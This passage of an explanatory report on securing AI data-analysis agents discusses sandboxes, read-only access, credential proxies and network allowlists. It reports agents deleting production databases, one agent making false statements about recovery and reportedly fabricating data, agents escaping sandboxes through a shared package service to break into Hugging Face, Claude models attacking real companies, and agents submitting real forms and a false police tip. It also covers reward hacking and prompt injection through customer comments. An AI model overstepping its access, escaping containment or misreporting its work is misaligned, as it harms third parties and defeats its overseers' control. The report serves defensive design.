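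The retailer can avoid both problems by combining the two approaches. The agent gets its own account without write grants, and it can read a table only if the person asking can read it too. DeepSeek's platform has a similar rule for managing sandboxes, though not for reading data. According to Huang and colleagues, users and agents there can pass on only permissions they hold themselves.

*Data Product MCP* (Tonnarelli, Scaramuzza and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that connects an AI agent to a marketplace of company datasets and restricts access by purpose. The agent has to state why it wants a dataset, and the data's owner either decides personally or sets rules for automatic approval. Before each query runs, a language model checks whether the query complies with the approved purpose and the rules attached to the data.

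Such a check could stop an agent approved to study refunds from querying salaries, even if the person using it is allowed to see both. But it depends on a model's interpretation of a purpose written in ordinary language, so it is more useful as an addition to database permissions than as a replacement for them.

### Credentials and outbound connections

Any account the agent uses needs a credential, usually a password or a token. If the credential is inside the sandbox, any code there can read it. The agent might also print it in a report by mistake or reveal it in response to an injected instruction. Developers often leave credentials in configuration files, which is where Anthropic's agent searched after its login error.

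*Tracekit Box* keeps only a placeholder for the credential in the virtual machine. The machine's requests go through a proxy on the host, which inserts the real credential in one field of requests to specified destinations. The proxy blocks any traffic it can read that contains the placeholder or the credential anywhere else, and it removes the credential from replies.

Other designs separate credentials from the agent less completely. Wu and colleagues remove settings whose names suggest a password, key or token before starting the model's process, but note that a token in the operating system's settings can still reach helper programs that do not use it. Tonnarelli and colleagues' system keeps the user's private keys in a configuration file that the chat application uses to start the database connection.

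Tomitsuka and colleagues divide the work between two servers. One handles database queries, and the other runs the agent's Python code, which receives query results as files. The Python code needs no connection to the database, so it needs no database password.

Keeping a credential outside the sandbox protects it from theft, but the agent can still send any request that the proxy or the database tool will accept. Narrow database grants are therefore necessary even if the agent never sees a password.

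The strictest network rule is to allow no outbound connections, which is practical if the builder can predict which software the agent will need. Tomitsuka and colleagues install 25 Python libraries in advance and give the sandbox no internet access. Zhang and colleagues let agents install any further packages they want, which normally requires a connection to a package repository.

DeepSeek's platform can permit such connections individually. In one example from Huang and colleagues, it allows the main Python package repository and blocks the JavaScript one. The platform also isolates the sandboxes from the trusted servers that direct them, allowing traffic between the two only through a single gateway.

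Allowing access to a package repository still carries some risk, because strangers write much of the code in it and every request sends some information out. Anthropic's sandbox software filters connections by domain, according to *Tracekit Box*. *Sandlock* argues for finer rules that also filter by request type and page, so that a company could allow downloads from a site but refuse uploads to it. Such rules reduce the information an agent can send out but cannot eliminate it, since even a download request reveals which file the agent chose.

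### Scratch space and promotion

Destroying the scratch space after a run removes leftover copies of customers' data. It also helps meet Lampson's rule against memory between calls. If an injected instruction makes the agent save a misleading file, the file cannot affect later analyses.

*DA-Studio* gives each session its own container, confines the code to that session's folder and reclaims the container after a period of inactivity. The folder is outside the container, so a company that copied this design would have to delete the folder as well. To save time on short tasks, DeepSeek accepts a weaker arrangement in which it reuses containers prepared in advance, with what Huang and colleagues call "best-effort cleanup" between uses.

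Anything worth keeping has to be copied out of the scratch space before it is deleted, and the company needs to know what is being copied. *DA-Studio* compares the folder before and after each piece of code runs and registers every file the code added or changed. *Sandlock* aims to let users preview changes to files, then accept or discard them all. Either method could help the retailer notice that the agent had produced a spreadsheet of customers along with its one-page report.

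Promotion also requires some assurance that the version that takes effect is the one a reviewer approved. Wu and colleagues use a hash, a short code computed from a file or command, which in practice changes whenever the original does. A person's approval covers one exact query for a single use, so if the agent changes a date range, it has to ask again.

The same prototype tests each finished dashboard against live data and records the hash of the version it tested. It previews only that version. The standalone agent has no tool for publishing dashboards on the company's platform, because a separate workflow handles publication.

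Approving every query would probably not work well at the retailer, given Anthropic's test of manual approval. A hash is more promising at promotion, where the reviewer has one finished report or query to read. For example, if the retailer wanted to add the size-chart comparison to its nightly reporting, an engineer could approve one version of the query and the pipeline could run only that version.

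### Where documented systems depart from the strict form

None of these systems applies every restraint in its strictest form. OpenAI's data agent is the least restricted, judging by its published description. It works on a data platform that holds over 600 petabytes and serves more than 3,500 employees, though Xu and colleagues do not say how many of them use the agent. The agent queries the live data warehouse, draws on company documents and Slack messages, searches the web, and publishes notebooks and reports. Xu and colleagues mention no sandbox or read-only database account, so the employee's existing permissions appear to be the main limit on the agent.

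A builder might give up a restraint by letting an agent keep memory between sessions, because memory can save time. In one pair of screenshots, the agent had been working on a question about daily users for more than 22 minutes without memory, but finished it in 1 minute 22 seconds with memory. Employees can save a correction for themselves or for everyone, and the agent asks them before it saves what it has learned. A mistaken correction in the shared memory could distort other people's analyses long after the original session. Disposable scratch space prevents this kind of carry-over.

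Web search creates a different risk because it lets an agent with access to confidential tables send out queries it wrote and read text written by strangers.

Xu and colleagues reduced the number of tools after finding that overlapping ones confused the agent. They wanted to make the agent more reliable, but an agent with fewer tools also has fewer ways to cause harm.

Argo-Bench's reference agent is much closer to the strict form in how it reads data. The benchmark simulates a food-delivery company in New York, with 7.5 billion rows of records in 235 tables. The agent has a read-only query tool and runs Python under gVisor with 4 GiB of memory, one processor and 10 GiB of temporary disk space. Each query displays its first 50 rows and saves up to a million rows in the sandbox. This does little to limit how many records the agent reads, since four queries could copy a list of all 3.4 million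 active customers into the sandbox.

The main departure is that the agent can act on its findings, using a separate set of commands to ban customers, freeze payments to suppliers and correct couriers' pay. The prompt prohibits modifying the warehouse, but many of the agent's tasks involve decisions that affect other parts of the business. A wrongful ban harms nobody in a simulation, but if a company connected the same commands to its real systems, the agent would in effect have write access to production unless a person reviewed each decision before it took effect.

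CODA-BENCH combines read-only data with a container that has 4 GB of memory, two processor cores and 600 seconds for each task. The container shares the host's kernel and allows new packages. Those choices are reasonable because the data come from the public data-science site Kaggle and Zhang and colleagues excluded personal information, so a leak would do little damage. The retailer needs more protection than this container would offer for its customers' purchase histories.

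QDash, by contrast, gives its agent less freedom than any of the others but runs the code inside the server itself. A fault in the checker could therefore affect every user of the server, whereas runaway code in one of DeepSeek's microVMs would first have to get past a separate kernel. Each design seems to relax the restraints that matter least in its own setting, so a company with different data or users should not adopt one unchanged.

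### What builders' accounts can establish

Published designs are good evidence that these restraints can run at scale and that sandboxing is fast and convenient enough for ordinary use. One unit of DeepSeek's platform serves about 3 million sandboxes a day, with more than 380,000 running at once. Tomitsuka and colleagues graded 9,869 runs of agents that were limited to read-only queries, isolated with gVisor and denied internet access.

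The published accounts also show what builders worried about. Huang and colleagues treat agents as untrustworthy and expect them to corrupt files, exhaust resources or interfere with other parts of the system.

The published designs are much weaker evidence of how often the restraints fail. Tonnarelli and colleagues assessed their system by asking 16 data governance experts for their opinions, and none of the experts was asked to attack it. OpenAI's team continually tests its data agent against questions with known answers, but those tests measure whether its queries are correct, not whether it stays within its limits.

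Wu and colleagues came closer to testing the restraints themselves. They created ten faults, such as a query that changed after approval, and none led to an unapproved action outside the system. The ten were not a random sample of everything that could go wrong, because the builders chose faults they had already thought of. Even if the sample had been random, a failure rate as high as 26 per cent would still produce ten clean results about one time in twenty. Wu and colleagues say their results do not establish that the system is ready for production.

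The escape during Argo-Bench's development is more informative in one respect, because nobody had planned it as a test. But the report does not state how many development runs could have allowed an escape, so readers cannot calculate a rate from it either. Builders would have to publish how often agents tried to cross a boundary and how often they succeeded, and none of these accounts gives both figures.

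## Incidents in which AI agents could write to production

In three widely reported cases between July 2025 and April 2026, an AI agent with write access to production deleted, or reportedly deleted, part of it. The agents were building or maintaining software rather than analysing data, but the refund agent could do similar damage if its permissions allowed it.

These cases are better evidence of how such losses happen than of how often they happen. They became public because a customer complained online or employees spoke to a newspaper, and nobody has published a count of the runs in which an agent had similar access and did no damage. The AI Incident Database, whose *SaaStr* page lists the first case, collects only reports of harm. Most of the accounts also come from people with something at stake, such as a customer who lost data or a company that sells the agent.

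### Replit, July 2025

Replit lets people build software by describing what they want to an agent. Jason Lemkin, who founded the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, spent nine days building an app this way. According to SaaStr, the agent then deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

heise online's *Artificial intelligence* explains that the agent could delete production data because Replit used one database for previews, testing and production. Lemkin had told the agent to stop making changes. Fortune (2025) reports that the deletion happened during a "code and action freeze", but the freeze evidently did not remove the agent's write access.

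The agent also told Lemkin that the data could not be recovered. He believed it, although Replit's introductory guide described a rollback feature that covered database changes, as The Stack pointed out. A rollback worked the next day, according to 80 Level. Heise online reported that Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work. SaaStr gives a similar figure for the time spent on the app before the deletion, so the loss may have been smaller once the data were restored.

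Nobody seems to dispute the deletion, but it is less clear why the agent made false statements. Lemkin said it lied, and SFist (2025) relays his complaint that it fabricated reports and user data to cover up what had happened. According to TechTarget, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent lacked access to the proper internal documents. That could explain a wrong answer about recovery, but it would not explain why the agent invented data.

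### Amazon Web Services, December 2025

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, allowed the company's own programming agent, Kiro, to change a system that customers use. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was interrupted for 13 hours. According to The Standard, this account comes from unnamed sources who spoke to the Financial Times. A senior employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervening, according to OODA Loop's *Multiple AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims*. The employee described at least two outages as "small but entirely foreseeable".

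Amazon attributed the interruption to user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that a user takes on). It said the event affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers had contacted it about the interruption. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro requests authorisation before every action by default.

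The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. Amazon does not deny in its statement that Kiro deleted the environment, and excessive permissions are compatible with what the newspaper's sources described. Amazon does dispute the importance of the agent's role, which it called a coincidence, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Amazon also calls the interruption brief and says the claim of a second AWS outage is "entirely false". It does not say in its statement whether the engineer approved the deletion or had turned off Kiro's requests for authorisation, so the case reveals little about how well approval works.

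### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, had an agent working on a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the live system meant for testing. The agent was the programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* is the fullest account of what happened.

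The agent found that a credential did not match. Without being asked, it tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It searched for a token that would allow the deletion and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and did not know that it could also delete storage. The agent deleted the production database with a single request that took nine seconds, and Railway's system did not require confirmation.

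Railway kept the volume's backups in the same volume, so they seemed to be gone too, and the newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived at rental firms to collect cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) reports an outage of more than 30 hours. On 27 April Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

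Railway's version is by Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. It agrees with Crane's on the token and the request, but differs on two points:

- Crane wrote that every Railway token has unlimited powers. Abdelwahab replies that customers could already limit a token to one project or environment, but he concedes that the process of creating one did not make the choice obvious.
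- Crane believed that the recent backups no longer existed. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion only made them look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps separate backups offsite for disasters.

The narrower tokens might not have helped much. Abdelwahab describes them as limiting where a token works but not what it can do there, except in a separate system meant for outside apps. A token for managing the live site's domains might therefore still have been able to delete the site's storage.

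When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. If that is true, the agent was working around an obstacle and made an honest mistake about what it was deleting. But a model can later give a plausible explanation that doesn't match what led to the action. A log of what the agent wrote before it sent the request would be better evidence.

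### What read-only access would have changed

| Case | Write access that the task required | Would read-only access to production have prevented the deletion? |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | A development database | Yes |
| AWS | The live environment, if the agent was to make the repair itself | Yes, but it would have prevented the repair too |
| PocketOS | The staging environment | Only if the restriction covered the hosting company's controls as well as the database |

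Replit is the simplest case. To build an app, the agent needed write access to a database, but not to the one that held live records. It should not have been changing anything during the freeze, so withdrawing its write permission would not have hindered any legitimate work. Masad promised to separate the development and production databases, and Replit now gives each published app its own production database. Changes to the database's structure reach production when the user publishes the app. This is a simple form of promotion, but it does little to protect a user who publishes without checking the changes.

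A read-only database account would not have been enough at PocketOS, because the agent asked Railway to remove the storage underneath the database, and database permissions cannot prevent that. An isolated sandbox with no outbound connections would have stopped the agent from reaching Railway, even if the token had been inside. The case is therefore better evidence for combining isolation with read-only access than for either alone.

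With read-only access, the AWS agent could have diagnosed the problem and proposed a repair, but an engineer would have had to carry it out. That would have taken longer, which matters when a service is failing. Amazon seems to have accepted some delay, since it now requires peer review for access to production.

Engineers can also cause incidents by following an AI tool's bad advice. Fortune (2026) reported in March that an internal Amazon document had named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a series of outages in the company's retail business, but that someone later deleted the reference. Amazon says that only one of those incidents involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and a read-only agent could have given the same advice.

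### Instructions compared with permissions

In the Replit and PocketOS incidents, the agent had instructions that should have prevented the deletion. Lemkin had ordered a freeze. Crane's project rules prohibited guessing, and Cursor's own rules, as the agent quoted them, prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Crane concluded that such prompts are "advisory, not enforcing".

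The wording of Cursor's rule shows one reason why. It refers to destructive commands in the version-control program git, and deleting a storage volume through a hosting company doesn't involve git. Most people would see that the rule's purpose covers the deletion, but the protection depended on the model making the same inference. A token without permission to delete would have prevented the deletion however the model read the rule.

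Agents may still follow instructions most of the time. An agent that obeys an order not to delete a database doesn't make the news, so these cases don't show how often agents obey. A correctly set permission blocks every attempt, but an instruction may not be enough even if agents almost always obey it. If an agent obeys such an order in 99.9 per cent of the situations where breaking it would seem to help with the task, the chance of at least one violation over 1,000 independent situations is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent.

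Crane was already using Anthropic's flagship model at the time, though a better model might raise the rate. Three months later, the newer Claude Opus 5 destroyed a developer's database after misidentifying production as a test environment. Backups restored only part of the data (Antipov, 2026, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*).

Software restrictions can also fail, especially if they are part of the agent's own program. Cursor's Plan Mode is supposed to limit the agent to read-only operations until the user approves a plan. According to Crane, an agent deleted files in December 2025 after its user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in how Plan Mode enforced its limits. Permission checks run by the database or hosting company would not depend on Cursor's code being correct.

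Instructions are still useful for rules that permissions cannot express. The retailer can tell its agent to ignore customers' names when they are irrelevant to refunds, but a database cannot easily enforce that rule on free-text comments. A company has no good reason to rely on an instruction to prevent deletion when it can withhold the permission to delete.

### The objection that the credential was at fault

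Amazon argues that a misconfigured role could cause the same problem with any developer tool or manual action. This argument also applies to PocketOS, where anyone with the token could have deleted the database.

For example, on 13 April 2026, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a customer of the same hosting company, Railway, was trying to resolve a conflict between two volumes and deleted the wrong one with the same type of request. The deleted volume contained the customer's production data. The customer's report, *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), does not mention an agent. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions made through the company's website. After the PocketOS case, Railway extended that period to all deletions, which protects customers whether or not they use agents.

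The objection correctly identifies the weakness, but read-only access is itself a way of narrowing a credential, so this is hardly an argument against it. It is a better argument against treating these incidents as proof that the models were unusually reckless. Gizmodo replies to Amazon that a person could have made the same mistake but didn't. That is true of the December outage, but it doesn't show that people make such mistakes less often than models do, and none of these accounts compares the two rates.

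An agent may still make an excessive permission more dangerous. The customer who deleted the wrong volume had meant to delete a different one. The PocketOS agent was working on a task in staging when it went looking for a token, then used the token for something its owner did not know it allowed. A person who used that token only to manage domains might never have discovered its other permissions. Abdelwahab similarly writes that an agent's actions are less closely tied to its task than a person's are, though Railway has an obvious interest in drawing attention to the agent.

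Telling companies to configure their credentials properly is therefore not enough. Crane thought he had created a token for domains, and Amazon's engineer had a role with more permissions than expected. A large retailer probably has a few such mistakes in its own systems. It should try to find them, but it can also keep the refund agent in a sandbox that contains no other credentials and cannot reach the systems that would accept them.

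## Incidents in which sandboxed AI agents went beyond their limits

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that agents in training or testing had reached computers outside the environments built to contain them. Nobody had given these agents write access to a production system, so the incidents test sandboxing more directly than the deletions at Replit and PocketOS do. Most of the agents got out through a connection that their builders had allowed for another purpose or had left open by mistake.

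### OpenAI's software-package service, May to July

OpenAI trains and evaluates agents in containers. Some tasks need extra software, so OpenAI let the containers get packages from an internal service instead of contacting public package repositories directly. The technical report that OpenAI published in August 2026 describes how agents used this service to get out of their containers.

On 8 May an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to documents on Google Drive, which it could not open because it had no internet access. OpenAI had not intended the task to be impossible. The agent kept looking for a solution and eventually tried to reach the internet through the package service. The attempt failed, but in the process the agent wrote a file to the service.

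All the agents used the same credential for the service, and it allowed them to write files as well as download packages. On 12 May an agent that needed a protein database file reasoned that an agent in another environment might have it, and left a note in the service asking for a copy. The next day other agents found notes like this and began leaving their own, which they could do without exploiting any flaw.

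By 26 May agents had reached the internet through a flaw in the service, helped partly by information they had exchanged there. A month later, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation gained administrator control of the service, and on 4 July their heavy use made it unavailable. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new work, restricted the requests agents could make, and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. The next day agents found another way to leave notes in the same kind of service.

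The evaluation, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. The agents looked for the answers online instead of solving the tasks as intended. They got out through the package service again and guessed that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the solutions. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into its production systems, using credentials exposed on the internet and flaws in Hugging Face's own software. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process its datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. On 20 July OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion, after missing several earlier warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

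### A service meant for reading was shared storage

The containers isolated the agents from one another, but the agents could still communicate through the package service, which was a storage channel in Lampson's terms. Destroying the containers after each run would not have removed the notes, which were stored in the package service.

The same thing could happen at the retailer if it ran many analyses a day and let every agent write to one package store. Suppose a hostile customer comment led the refund agent to leave a false note there about how the sales tables work. The note would remain after the company destroyed the refund agent's scratch space. An agent studying delivery times a week later might read the note and believe it, even though its own data contained nothing hostile.

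A credential that can only download packages removes the obvious way of leaving notes. Giving each run its own credential also helps, because staff can revoke one run's access without stopping the others and can tell which agent made which request. But OpenAI's experience in July suggests that blocking one way of writing to a service is not enough if the service has others.

A better test is noninterference between two agents. If one agent's requests were removed from the history, the service's responses to the other should be exactly the same. A store that saves a copy of each package on first request fails this test slightly, because the second request is faster. That leaves a narrow covert channel, which matters much less than a place where agents can write whole sentences.

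### An allowed service brings its own reach

An allowlist does not restrict which computers the allowed services contact. A package service usually has to fetch new packages from the internet, so an agent that can make it fetch something else also has internet access. Under Lampson's transitivity rule, OpenAI had in effect trusted a product designed to distribute software as part of its security boundary.

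The events of 9 July show how much weaker the allowed package service was than the rest of the boundary. Two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. One of them then tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls, the second layer of defence, blocked that connection as designed, but they allowed access to the package service, which the agent exploited to reach the internet.

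OpenAI also ran a web cache that let some agents read internet pages under central controls. On 26 May, agents with this access found six Hugging Face credentials that other people had exposed, and used them to create a repository there. One agent then set up a small program on Hugging Face that could relay web traffic. OpenAI found no evidence that this was connected to the July intrusion. The incident shows that allowlisting a site where visitors can publish content or run code is risky, even if the agent only needs to read from it.

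The simplest remedy is a package store that staff fill in advance and that has no outbound connection. Tomitsuka and colleagues' 25 preinstalled libraries have much the same effect. An agent that needs a package nobody anticipated has to ask for it or manage without it, but this would rarely matter for a refund analysis in SQL and ordinary Python.

OpenAI removed the service from these environments rather than just repairing it, and required every run to use a microVM. The report also describes a new design in which high-risk work has no direct or indirect internet access, apart from a cached service that some tasks need. Two separate layers enforce this, one around the sandbox and one around the whole computer cluster, and a compromised service should not be able to change its own network limits.

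### Why the agents kept looking for another way

OpenAI attributes the incident partly to what the models learned in training. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing tasks, and the model may get the same reward for completing them in unintended ways, which researchers call reward hacking. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a practice social media site, but the site had no setting for the time. The agent found that its browser had full administrative rights on the machine and used them to change the time. OpenAI says that models received a positive reward in cases like this.

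The rate of such probing increased over one of the training runs for the main model in the incident. OpenAI had also trained its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and believes they generalised this to unofficial channels. It describes the incident as an outlier in which several conditions coincided, including impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents.

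An experiment in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives this explanation some independent support. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments in which it was possible to cheat. In simulated scenarios, some based on the Hugging Face incident, the trained model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. The model misbehaved less before this training. Another language model simulated the results of every action, so the experiment is better evidence of what the trained model would try than of what it could accomplish.

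A company that uses agents but doesn't train them can only decide what those agents can access. It did not control the training that made them persistent, and it cannot inspect that training. Persistence is also part of what makes an agent useful. The refund agent had to abandon one hypothesis and repair a query before it found the size chart.

### Anthropic's tests with an open internet connection

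OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own cybersecurity evaluations for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported in July that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January.

All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, where a model has to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompts stated that the model was in a simulation and had no internet access. But an outside partner, Irregular, had built the environments, and a misunderstanding between the two companies had left a live internet connection in place. The agents therefore had no need to break out of anything:

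- Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company and attacked a real one with the same name. It did this in four separate runs, which obtained credentials and access to a database containing several hundred rows of production data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen real systems ran it, and Mythos 5 used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
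- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", because the models had written that they believed the targets were part of the exercise. By September, it thought it had given those statements too much weight.

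Anthropic reran parts of the incidents with altered evidence. Mythos 5 kept attacking when there were clearer signs that it was on the real internet, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when there were hints that the attack was unauthorised. The research model carried on in most of its reruns, so its decision to stop in the original incident may have been luck.

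Anthropic now describes biased reasoning and recklessness as faults in the models. Biased reasoning means interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and recklessness means being willing to continue the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended. These explanations are compatible because the models could do damage only with an open connection, and whether they then did so depended on their reasoning.

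The incidents also show that the wording of a prompt can make a missing restriction more harmful. Telling the models that they had no internet access did not prevent them from using it, and it gave them a reason to treat real companies as fictional. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as descriptions of the environment. An instruction still applies if the network settings are wrong.

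In its August account, Anthropic acknowledges that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. By default, partners must now use a hardened sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model, and must verify this before every evaluation. They should also confirm that each task has a solution and run a monitor that can end the evaluation. For its own evaluations, Anthropic built a classifier that blocks escape attempts before the harness carries them out.

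The easiest measure for a retailer to copy is verifying the configuration. Before each run, a short script inside the sandbox can try to contact several outside addresses, and the harness can refuse to start the agent if any connection succeeds. This check would probably have revealed Irregular's open connection, but it would have missed the problem with OpenAI's package service, because direct connections were blocked in that case.

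### When fetching a web page changes something

The cases that Anthropic disclosed on 9 October 2026 are closer to everyday analysis. They came mostly from evaluations in which agents used the live web, although one came from an Anthropic researcher's ordinary use of Claude. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes these examples:

| What the agent was working on | What it did | What made this possible |
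|---|---|---|
| A calculation with a university's public analysis tool, which returned an error | Ran commands on the university's server and completed the calculation | A flaw in a script on the server |
| A practice copy of a government form | Submitted the real form after the copy failed to load or the agent closed it by accident | The live form was still within reach |
| An online form that it was supposed to leave unsubmitted | Submitted the form several times, expecting another confirmation page | The form took effect without one |
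| A local government's property map | Retrieved data that the public normally has to pay for | The site sends working access tokens to browsers |
| A state agency's public dashboard, for the researcher | Queried the underlying database without paying | The site gives every visitor a token |
| Example tasks on randomly chosen web pages | Sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide | The form required no name, and the agent's instructions did not prohibit submitting forms |

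Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal and the cases much less serious than the break-ins it had reported earlier. The police department had flagged the tip as spam and never forwarded it. But the department objected that its safeguards did not make it less serious for an AI system to pose as someone who knew about a killing.

Reading a web page involves sending a request to somebody else's computer. A browser normally retrieves a page with a GET request and submits most forms with a POST request. By convention, GET should only retrieve information, but the site's developers decide what a request does, and many links trigger an action as soon as somebody opens them. If the retailer's agent opened every link in a supplier's email to see where it led, it might confirm a delivery or cancel a subscription.

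A request also carries information out. The agent can put text of its choice in a page's address, and whoever runs the site can record it. An address of 2,000 characters, each one of 64 possible symbols, holds 12,000 bits. Identifying one of the retailer's 8 million customers takes 23 bits, so the address could identify 521 of them, more than three times as many as the one-page report could in ordinary prose.

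Limiting the length of web addresses reduces this capacity and blocks some attacks on websites. Anthropic limited address length in some of its tools, but several models, including Claude Opus 5, got around the limits with free link-shortening services. Creating a short link also gives the full address to another company.

The retailer cannot impose read-only access on a server it does not own. It controls the permissions on its own sales database, but the university or the government agency controls those on its website and may have set them carelessly. A filter that allows only GET requests would stop most form submissions, but not GET requests that have side effects. Strictly read-only use of the web requires pages that have already been downloaded, so that the agent sends no requests to the site.

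Anthropic has suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it is confident in its safeguards, and has moved some evaluations offline or discontinued them, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. Its new detection tools blocked all the reported cases in tests, but Anthropic already knew about those cases when it tested the tools.

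Anthropic again blames training environments that rewarded models for getting around restrictions. UA.News' *Anthropic cuts off internet access for internal AI agent tests*, which summarises a TechCrunch article, adds that Anthropic still considers its alignment training insufficient for web search and computer use. The company also plans to move its internal agents to central infrastructure with strong isolation. Search Engine Journal notes that Anthropic announced no change to web access in the products it sells.

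### How far the incidents apply to ordinary analysis

The break-ins at Hugging Face and in Anthropic's capture-the-flag exercises are poor evidence of how often an ordinary data agent would attack another company, because the evaluators had asked the models to attack something and had switched off safeguards that normally block such work. Anthropic thinks these behaviours are unlikely to arise in ordinary use. In an evaluation OpenAI created afterwards, giving the model the instructions and harness of a commercial product could reduce its tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks more than a hundredfold.

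But nobody had asked the spreadsheet agent or the agent that ran commands on the university's server to attack anything. Each had an ordinary task that required something it could not get in the usual way. An agent analyzing refunds could easily run into the same problem. The old size chart might exist only as an image on a supplier's website, or the software that reads it might fail. The agent could then report that the chart was unavailable or look for another way to get it.

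The university case is a better reason than the spreadsheet case to expect that an agent doing routine analysis may sometimes exceed its permissions. It involved a finished analysis and a real server that belonged to somebody else, and it started with an ordinary error message. The spreadsheet agent was still in training, and its attempt failed. Neither case shows that an agent doing routine analysis would go as far as the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

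The disclosures do not provide a usable rate either. Anthropic's July review found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500, but it missed the fourth incident, and the rate may be too low for a badly configured sandbox. It is also a poor guide to how agents behave when they have an open connection and no legitimate way to finish, because Anthropic did not report how many of the runs were in that position. When Anthropic simulated such a situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30 per cent. Those rates are probably far too high for refund analysis, because the exercise was designed to provoke the behaviour.

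A company can remove the connections without knowing how often such incidents happen. The retailer's sandbox has no package service or web access, so most of the routes in these incidents would not exist there. The agents that took control of the virtual machine around their sandbox are a greater concern, because they defeated the isolation itself. On 19 July, other agents at OpenAI escaped a container through a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel, which containers share with their host. This strengthens the case for a microVM and prompt security updates, even in a company that runs only a few analyses a day.

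The strict sandbox still allows access to one service, the database, which deserves the same scrutiny as OpenAI's package service. Before version 15, PostgreSQL by default let every account create tables in a shared area, so agents that could not change the sales data could still have left one another notes. PostgreSQL also has optional extensions that let a query contact other databases. To prevent outbound access from the sandbox, an administrator should disable those extensions for the agent's account and block outbound connections from the database server.

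## Experiments with hostile instructions hidden in the data

Blocking the sandbox's connections does not stop the agent from reading hostile text that is already in the database. The agent reads customers' comments in step 2 of the refund analysis, and a prompt injection in one of them can still affect the report.

### How outsiders' text reaches the model

Comments are the most obvious route for hostile text, but people outside a company also write support tickets and name the files they upload. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) put hostile text in the product names in a simulated retailer's database, because sellers on an online marketplace write those names themselves. An analyst would normally treat a product name as a label and not think to check it for instructions.

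*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains that models are vulnerable to hidden instructions because instructions and data reach them as one sequence of tokens, and they cannot reliably identify which parts came from the user. Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, in which a database runs text from a web form as part of a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the form's contents to the database separately, but language models have no equally dependable way to separate instructions from data.

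Hostile text can influence the model only if it enters the prompt. Python code can count the comments that contain the word "small" without the model reading any of them. If the agent read twenty of October's 57,400 refunds at random, it would see a particular comment about once in 2,870 runs. An attacker could improve those odds by submitting many comments. An agent that decided to read every complaint about sizes would also see far more than twenty.

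### One planted comment in the refund analysis

Suppose a customer returns a pair of shoes and writes an instruction for AI systems in the return comment. The agent reads it in step 2 and obeys. The consequences depend on the instruction and on whether the sandbox can connect to anything outside it.

| Aim of the planted instruction | Outbound access blocked | Outbound access allowed |
|---|---|---|
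| Send customers' addresses to an outside server | The connection fails and the log records the attempt | The addresses leave within seconds, and nobody can get them back |
| Put customers' addresses in the report | The manager receives them, and so does anyone the manager forwards the report to | The same |
| Blame the new shoe supplier | The report contains a false finding | The same |
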